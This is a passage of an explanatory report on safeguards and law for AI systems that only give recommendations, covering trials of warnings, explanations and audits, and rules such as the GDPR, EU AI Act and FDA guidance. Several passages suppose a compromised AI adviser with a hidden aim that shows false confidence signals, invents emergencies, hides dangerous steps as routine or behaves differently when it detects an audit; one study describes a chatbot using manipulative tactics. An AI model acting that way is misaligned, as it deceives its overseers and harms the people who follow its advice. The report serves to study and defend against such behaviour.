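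The design may also be expensive to adopt. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan calls for training the main components from scratch, so developers couldn't simply adapt their existing models. The proof also requires that developers not reward the Predictor for bringing about particular results in the world. If Gwern is right that systems learn best by acting and seeing what happens, a company that accepts this restriction may fall behind one that doesn't.

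Even a perfectly honest Predictor could be part of a harmful system. A criminal could ask it which attack would succeed, and Bengio and colleagues exclude such misuse from their proof. They also acknowledge that someone could build the Predictor into an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of software that proposes installing a patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. It concludes that developers must also examine the safety of the whole system.

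Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes Scientist AI as a safeguard for other AI systems, one of the uses Bengio and colleagues proposed. In that role, its estimates could automatically determine whether another agent may act. If Scientist AI underestimated a danger, the agent would act without anyone having seen the estimate.

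## Which safeguards make advice safer, and by how much?

A safeguard can make bad recommendations rarer, make recipients less likely to follow them, or limit the damage they do. Most trials have tested the second approach. In the trials below, the adviser never adapted to the safeguard, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards would protect against a capable adviser with a hidden aim.

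| Safeguard | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several models' answers | Chance that a recommendation is bad | Tests on models, without recipients |
| Warnings and confidence signals | Adoption of bad recommendations | Randomised trials, one of them with doctors |
| Explanations | Adoption of bad recommendations | Randomised experiments with conflicting results |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Adoption of bad recommendations | Randomised experiments with mixed results |
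| Evidence the adviser does not control | Adoption of bad recommendations | A study of reading order, otherwise argument |
| Delays before irreversible steps | Damage from each bad recommendation | Argument only |
| Audits of totals | How long bad advice continues | Argument only |

### Combining several models

The log filter and the scores that penalise unsuitable products, described earlier, are meant to make bad recommendations rarer. A company can also consult a second adviser and act only when the two agree. Suppose the IT assistant makes 20 bad recommendations out of 2,000, and a second model makes mistakes equally often. If their mistakes are independent, the second model will probably get all 20 of those cases right, and the disagreement will reveal the errors. If it makes 12 of the same mistakes, those 12 bad recommendations will reach the technician with both models in agreement.

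Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this is especially true of accurate models and of models with the same developer or underlying design. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. This comparison somewhat understates the value of voting, because the vote included weaker models and a company may not know in advance which model is best.

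*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests a method for exposing some of the mistakes that models share. The method pairs each claim with its opposite, so exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both "this update is safe" and "this update is unsafe" must be wrong about one of them, even if a second model gives the same answers. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

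A second adviser from another developer should help against a bias that comes from one owner or one model's training. It helps less against false data, because both models may read the same poisoned log.

### Warnings and traffic lights

The most direct trial evidence on wrong advice comes from Qazi and colleagues. Their earlier trial found that flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* then tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

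The trial used two safeguards. One was a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other was a signal for each case, with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. A control group saw only the recommendations.

Physicians with the reminder and signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the benefit came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points across six cases, so the overall gain of 7.6 points may offset around half of such a loss. That comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval includes much smaller benefits.

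The trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. The traffic light probably did more, since a doctor can't tell from an average accuracy rate which recommendation is wrong. The wording of such a reminder may also matter. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, presented the AI's error rate to participants in two ways and found that stressing the risk of error protected them better than stressing accuracy.

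A confidence signal could do harm if it came from a compromised adviser. Suppose technicians review 20 bad recommendations, and they catch 40% of those with no signal, 80% of those with a red light and 10% of those with a green one. If the signal correctly turned red for 18 of the 20, they would catch about 15. A compromised adviser could show green for all 20, and they would catch only two, compared with eight if there were no signal. Taking the signal from other models avoids this problem, unless those models make the same mistake as the adviser or rely on the same false records.

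Warnings can also target manipulative wording. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot used a manipulative tactic at ten set points. For one group, a separate model monitored the conversation. When it detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and displayed a short prompt to reconsider, which users could dismiss.

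People with these warnings followed 53.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% for people without them. In one case, the chatbot favoured a hotel that was lower rated and more expensive than the alternative. Half of the people without warnings chose it, but only 13% of those with warnings did. Requiring a written reply to each warning seemed to make the warnings less effective, although the difference could be due to chance. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand did not reliably reduce compliance.

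Each group had only 30 people. Some of the steered suggestions were harmless, such as an ordinary travel tip that followed a compliment. The figures don't cover the chatbot's honest suggestions, so the warnings may have put people off good advice too. About a third of the warnings appeared where the researchers had not planned any manipulation. At that rate, people who used the tool for months might learn to ignore its warnings.

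A monitor that reads only the conversation would also miss false data and any options the adviser leaves out. Whoever runs the monitor could use it to steer people, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues call for independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

### When explanations make decisions worse

An explanation should help a recipient spot a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis.

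In the study, 623 laypeople decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI. The AI classified ten of them correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how each version changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

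| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was usually right, the explanations produced the largest average improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone.

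Whether a written explanation is worth adding depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm its mistakes do. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, explanations raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. If each wrong answer an explanation causes does ten times as much harm as each right answer does good, the AI must be right more than 93% of the time. A compromised adviser that steers only a few decisions could save its most persuasive explanations for those.

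The written explanations rarely included invented symptoms. More often, they cited a vague criterion, such as an uneven shape, for a mark that only partly met it. The language model wrote each explanation to support a prediction that another model had already made, so it could also produce a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin condition in each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and a written explanation by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

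That may be true, but doctors who were right about one time in nine had few correct answers that wrong advice could change, so their apparent resistance to it is weaker evidence than it looks. Written explanations did help the doctors get better at judging when to be confident, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

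Explanations helped more in the radiology experiment mentioned earlier, which covered 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments (*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*). Spitzer (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 7.2% compared with an answer alone. But a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

The effort needed to check advice may explain some of these differences. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI hints helped when they made the correct answer easy to verify, for example by directing a reader to one point in a long text, but failed when checking a hint took more effort than answering alone. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, but a layperson cannot easily judge whether a mole's border is suspiciously uneven. For the IT assistant, a link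 to the log entry behind a diagnosis may be more useful than a paragraph defending the diagnosis.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who form their own answer first have something to compare with the adviser's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) took this idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses are meant to interrupt hasty diagnoses. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

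Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, they clicked a button to see the advice, or they waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its advice immediately, and 27% of the time on average with the three designs. People with no AI identified it 49% of the time, so the designs reversed slightly less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

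Across all the questions, however, accuracy was almost the same with the three designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that the designs lowered participants' accuracy by about five points when its advice was good. The designs are therefore most useful where bad advice does much more damage than good advice prevents.

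The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait. Showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure was no better than showing the explanation alone. Participants found the designs that prompted them to think more complex, and people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses an interface by staff satisfaction could therefore easily pick a less safe one.

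Newer tests are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues had some participants judge each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction and others afterwards. Everyone made two decisions, so both groups had the same chance to reconsider, and their final accuracy was about the same. Seeing the prediction first did seem to increase the number of people who were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. The increase was 19 points among doctors who received written explanations, but that group had only about 40 members. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that the researchers had not expected this deference to be so clear in experienced clinicians.

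Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite Vejandla and colleagues' 2026 study of 373 people. In it, three designs of this type failed to reduce the effect of biased AI recommendations on decisions about whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence.

A tool called AI Consult uses a similar order in Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers type their notes and OpenAI's GPT-4o then checks them, and one officer credits the tool with helping to catch an infant's heart defect (Michigan Public, 2026). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at the company that runs the clinics, though staff needed active encouragement to use it.

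A later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients found that the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term health, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial compared the tool with ordinary care, so it does not show whether checking afterwards works better than advising first, but it does show that a busy clinic can use this arrangement.

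Deciding before seeing a recommendation protects the recipient only if the decision is independent of the adviser. If a technician reads the IT assistant's summary of the logs and writes down a diagnosis before asking for its recommendation, the diagnosis already relies on the assistant. The technician would need to read some of the logs directly.

### Evidence the adviser does not control

An outside source can expose a false claim even when the adviser's reasoning seems sound. It may help most if the recipient reads it before the advice. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who read both product reviews and AI summaries of them. The summaries influenced people most when they were read first and when they were negative. People who had already read the reviews often kept the same opinion after seeing the summary.

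Making outside evidence available is not enough. In the experiment with the barking dog, both hotels had links to their Google listings, where people could compare ratings and prices. Half of the people who got no warning still chose the worse hotel. A company could put the relevant facts next to the recommendation, from a database that the adviser can't edit, so that checking takes seconds.

When several AI advisers agree, their agreement can look like independent evidence even if it isn't. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved accuracy more than one did on two of the three tasks, and five gave no further benefit.

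The panel was dangerous when it was unanimously wrong. On the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed. Some of this gap may arise because the profiles that all three models got wrong were also more confusing to people. But all the participants had decided before seeing the advice, so deciding first did not by itself protect them from a unanimous panel.

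An owner who controls every adviser on a panel can easily make them agree. Showing the recipient which data each adviser used would at least make it easier to see whether a second opinion adds anything.

### Delays and audits

Some bad recommendations will get past every check, so a company also needs to limit the damage they cause. Suppose the IT assistant recommends a faulty update for 400 laptops. If technicians install it everywhere at once, all 400 fail. If they install it on ten first and wait a day, they might have a 90% chance of discovering the fault before updating the rest. The expected number of failures would then be 49, which is the first ten plus 10% of the other 390.

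The case for such delays rests on argument and ordinary engineering practice. They postpone the action, unlike the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested, which postponed the advice. This gives people time to see what happens, so a delay can work even if nobody doubts the recommendation. A compromised adviser could still propose a change that fails only after the waiting period. It could also invent an emergency, so it must not be able to waive the delay. The main drawback is a slower response to real emergencies, since postponing a security update leaves a known flaw open.

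Companies can reserve delays and careful review for steps that are hard to reverse. In the earlier example, checking all 2,000 of the IT assistant's monthly recommendations would cost $10,000. If only 100 involve deleting data or changing who has access to it, checking those would cost $500. Someone other than the adviser has to decide which steps are hard to reverse, because a compromised adviser could describe a dangerous step as routine.

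An audit of totals could reveal a slight tilt towards one brand, like the one described earlier, but it may need a very large number of cases. In the Kenyan trial, ReachMD reports, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% of those without. A simple trial would need about 160,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Epocrates similarly says that detecting modest improvements in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients, and suggests that future trials may have to measure the quality of care instead of rare medical events.

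Auditors could make up for the shortage of real cases by asking the adviser invented questions. A script could ask 10,000 times in an evening which of two laptops to buy, swapping the brand names in half of the questions so that any real difference between the laptops cancels out.

They could directly measure how often recipients accept bad advice by planting harmless but clearly wrong recommendations, as Anthropic did with its testers. If technicians accept 40 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

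No trial has shown that either audit reduces harm. Planted mistakes measure how well people catch obvious errors, and a capable adviser's bad recommendations may be much harder to spot. Invented questions reveal a bias only if the adviser answers them as it would real ones. An adviser that could recognise an audit might recommend both brands equally until the audit ended.

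## How does the law treat a system that only recommends?

Organisations can adopt safeguards voluntarily, but some laws require them. Whether a law covers a system that only recommends often depends on when its advice counts as a decision. The main test under European rules is how much the advice influences the outcome, and under American medical rules it is whether a professional could check the advice. The latest military commitments call only for a human to take part.

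| Rule | When it restricts a system that only recommends | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Someone draws strongly on its automated score in a choice that seriously affects a person | In force, with amendments under negotiation as of July |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | It works in a listed field, such as hiring or lending, and materially influences decisions | Apply to listed fields from 2 December 2027 |
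| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | It manipulates or deceives people in a way likely to cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| US medical device law | It analyses scans, advises patients, or gives professionals no real chance to check its advice | In force, with new guidance since January |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Not at all, if a human takes part in the decision | Announced in November, without details |

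### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A recommendation-only system seems to fall outside this rule because a person makes the final decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected a credit-scoring company's argument that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method,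 but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if its effect on the person is serious enough. The court found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions:

- **Decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble includes "a measure" that affects someone and gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. The court considered this broad enough to include calculating a score.
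- **Automation.** The court applied this condition to the score, which SCHUFA calculated automatically, and not to the lender's refusal.
- **Effect.** According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

For systems that only recommend, the most important part of the ruling is its treatment of automation. The court treated the score itself as the decision, so it didn't matter that a human was involved afterwards. If the court had looked for automation in the loan refusal instead, one bank employee reading the score might have been enough to avoid Article 22.

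The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and OQ would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't have the information.

Under the ruling, Article 22 is a ban that applies even if nobody complains. A company may produce such a score only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law firm Michalsons notes that the court left the German court to decide whether a national law authorises SCHUFA's scoring. The German court doubted that it does, because that law regulates how lenders use a score but not how SCHUFA produces one.

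### How strongly is "strongly"?

The ruling applies when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of those 95 without seeing the score, the score changed only five outcomes. If they would have refused 40, it changed 55. The refusal rate that persuaded the court is the same in both cases. But an applicant with a low score has almost no chance of a loan either way, so they have good reason to want an explanation.

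Under the test, an adviser's legal position also depends on how recipients use its advice. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it automatically but as information at a bank that investigates each applicant. A supplier therefore has to know how its clients use its scores, and a client has an incentive to add a brief human review that changes nothing.

In September 2026, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that having a human in the loop "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the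 time available. A loan officer who has two minutes per application and must justify every departure from the score would fail this standard.

Article 22 applies only to decisions about individuals, so it does not cover every kind of damage. If the IT assistant scored employees on how likely they are to leak data, and managers suspended nearly everyone with a high score, Article 22 would probably apply, even though the assistant only reads and recommends. It would not apply if technicians always followed the assistant's advice to install updates and one faulty update wiped every server, because that advice is not a decision about a person. It would also not cover most of the harm in the RealPage case, because the software recommended prices for apartments and did not assess individual renters.

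The rule may change because the EU is considering a separate law that would amend the GDPR. Governments postponed a vote planned for 29 June 2026 because they disagreed about the proposal's content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Advice that does not matter much

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams and assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Most of these produce scores or recommendations, so the Act does not treat advice as safe merely because a person decides whether to act on it.

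Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed field from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, preparatory tasks, and checks for unusual patterns in past human decisions. But a system in a listed field is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them.

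For example, recruitment software that converts CVs into a standard layout is probably exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but software that ranks the applicants is high-risk because it evaluates them individually, even if a manager reads every CV before choosing.

The exemption therefore covers fewer recommendation-only systems than it seems to. It excludes systems that influence decisions, and a recommendation system has little value if it never influences one. A test based on influence tracks the risk more closely than one based on who carries out the action.

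It is harder to apply to systems between those two. A program that searches an applicant's file before an interview may look preparatory, but if it leaves out the best references, it can change who gets the job. The supplier makes the initial assessment of whether its product qualifies, before seeing how customers will use it. The supplier also saves money if it decides that the product has little influence on decisions.

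Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the output and to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names as a particular concern for systems that provide recommendations. Its drafters evidently understood that a human decision-maker is not a sufficient safeguard.

Awareness is a modest requirement. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed a course on evaluating AI output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently missed half of the false matches, a quarter would get through. Two reviewers looking at the same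 blurred photograph would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real benefit may be smaller.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU had planned to introduce them for the listed fields in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the law firm Cooley says took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date. Until then, a company in the EU can use an AI to rank job applicants without complying with Article 14, though the GDPR still applies.

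### A ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems in every field. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

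The article can apply even if the AI carries out nothing itself, so an owner cannot defend a manipulative adviser by pointing out that the user made the final choice. It covers effects as well as aims, and an adviser could therefore break the rule even if nobody intended it to distort decisions.

The significant-harm requirement excludes much of the steering researchers have measured. A chatbot that steers a reader to the wrong novel, for example, costs them only a few dollars. An adviser that steered someone in debt into a ruinous investment would be much closer to a violation.

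A violation may also be hard to prove. A customer would have to show what they would have chosen without the manipulation, which researchers can establish only by comparing many people who used different advisers. It is also unclear whether leaving out a good option counts as a deceptive technique when everything the adviser states is true.

The Digital Omnibus added two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so they have little bearing on advice.

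### Medical advice that a doctor can check

The United States has a more explicit exemption for advisers in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean that the maker needs clearance or approval before selling it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them:

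1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not "rely primarily" on it.

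To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language which patient information the software needs, how they developed and tested it, and what data they relied on. The software should also point out missing or corrupted patient information. A program that matches a kidney patient's records to a published guideline can satisfy the criterion well, because the doctor can read the guideline and see which of its conditions the patient meets. A language model is harder to review because a description of its training does not show why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

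The FDA also considers whether the professional has time to check the software's advice. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts. If the same software predicted a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device, because the agency believes automation bias increases in urgent situations. The agency says this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a doctor who relies on warnings about drug interactions may miss one that the software doesn't flag.

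The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the previous version. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes a looser reading of the third criterion for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects the January changes to let more products reach the market without advance review. Lawyers in the National Law Review caution that "time-critical" could still describe many medical settings.

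The change is awkward because the doctor often needs to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and software that has missed a diagnosis will present its single answer as confidently as a correct one. The radiology experiment showed that a list of options would not necessarily be safer.

The main weakness of the fourth criterion is that it does not require evidence that doctors catch mistakes. It concerns what the maker intends and what the doctor could do. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had a real opportunity to review the advice, averaging more than 12 minutes per case, yet the flawed recommendations still did damage. The FDA acknowledges that some makers may need to test whether their product meets the criterion. In such a test, makers could plant errors and count how many of them doctors notice.

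The rule fits the evidence better in its treatment of patients. Wrong predictions about skin conditions misled laypeople more than doctors, and the exemption does not cover software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers. The FDA still chooses not to enforce device rules against some of these products. There is also a good argument for keeping an exemption for professionals. If every reminder about a blood test needed advance review, hospitals would get useful software later, and patients would suffer from mistakes it could have prevented.

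### "Humans must always retain control"

US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

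On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The plan's four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI serves good ends.

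These political statements are not binding. Bessent spoke of "any" military decision but also of "major" military actions. If the statements cover only major actions, an AI could carry out a small strike alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

The word "involved" is even vaguer. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, distinguishes between a person who approves each action, one who watches and can abort it, and one who only shaped the system's data and model beforehand. All three are involved in some sense, but only the first makes the system recommendation-only.

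Burnham's aim that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong is more demanding, because it requires people to understand what the AI is doing as well as be present. Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. If an AI only proposed changes to its successor and engineers approved each one, the engineers would formally be in control. But if they no longer understood the proposals, they could not tell when something was going wrong.

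### What a "human decides" rule settles

A rule that a human must decide on every attack prevents some disasters, because a software fault or a false sensor reading cannot start an attack by itself. The rule also gives someone a chance to refuse. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. For the same reason, the United States and China stated in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

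The rule does not specify where the human's information comes from. If one AI selects the targets, summarises the intelligence and estimates the civilian casualties, an officer who approves an attack may have no independent reason to doubt the AI. Petrov's judgement was valuable because he did not simply accept the computer's warning, but an officer who always accepted such warnings would also have satisfied the rule.

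It also leaves open how much time the human must spend on each decision. Suppose an AI proposes 240 targets in an eight-hour shift, and each takes 20 minutes to check properly. The officer has two minutes per target and could properly check only 24, but if the officer approves all 240, a human has still made every decision.

The best defence of the rule is that it makes an officer responsible for each attack. A court can punish an officer but not a program, and an officer who expects to be held responsible has a reason to ask questions before approving an attack. Without the rule, the commander could blame the software, its maker could blame the data, and nobody would be held responsible for the deaths. The rule is also simple enough for rival governments to accept even if they could not agree on how to test an AI's accuracy, though they cannot easily verify that their rivals are following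 it.

This defence is strong when the officer has the time, information and authority to refuse. Otherwise the rule may assign blame to the person least able to prevent the harm. Meta similarly pointed to the engineer who followed its agent's wrong advice rather than to the agent's ability to post answers without approval.

The SCHUFA ruling suggests a way to divide responsibility more fairly. The court held the company that produced the score responsible for it, even though a bank refused the loan. A military rule could likewise hold the officer responsible for approving an attack, the commander for setting a pace that leaves time for real checks, and the supplier for the quality of the advice.

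Any such division of responsibility depends on knowing what happened after each approval. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while planning more autonomous targeting. Without those records, investigators could identify the officer who approved an attack but might never learn that the advice behind it was wrong.
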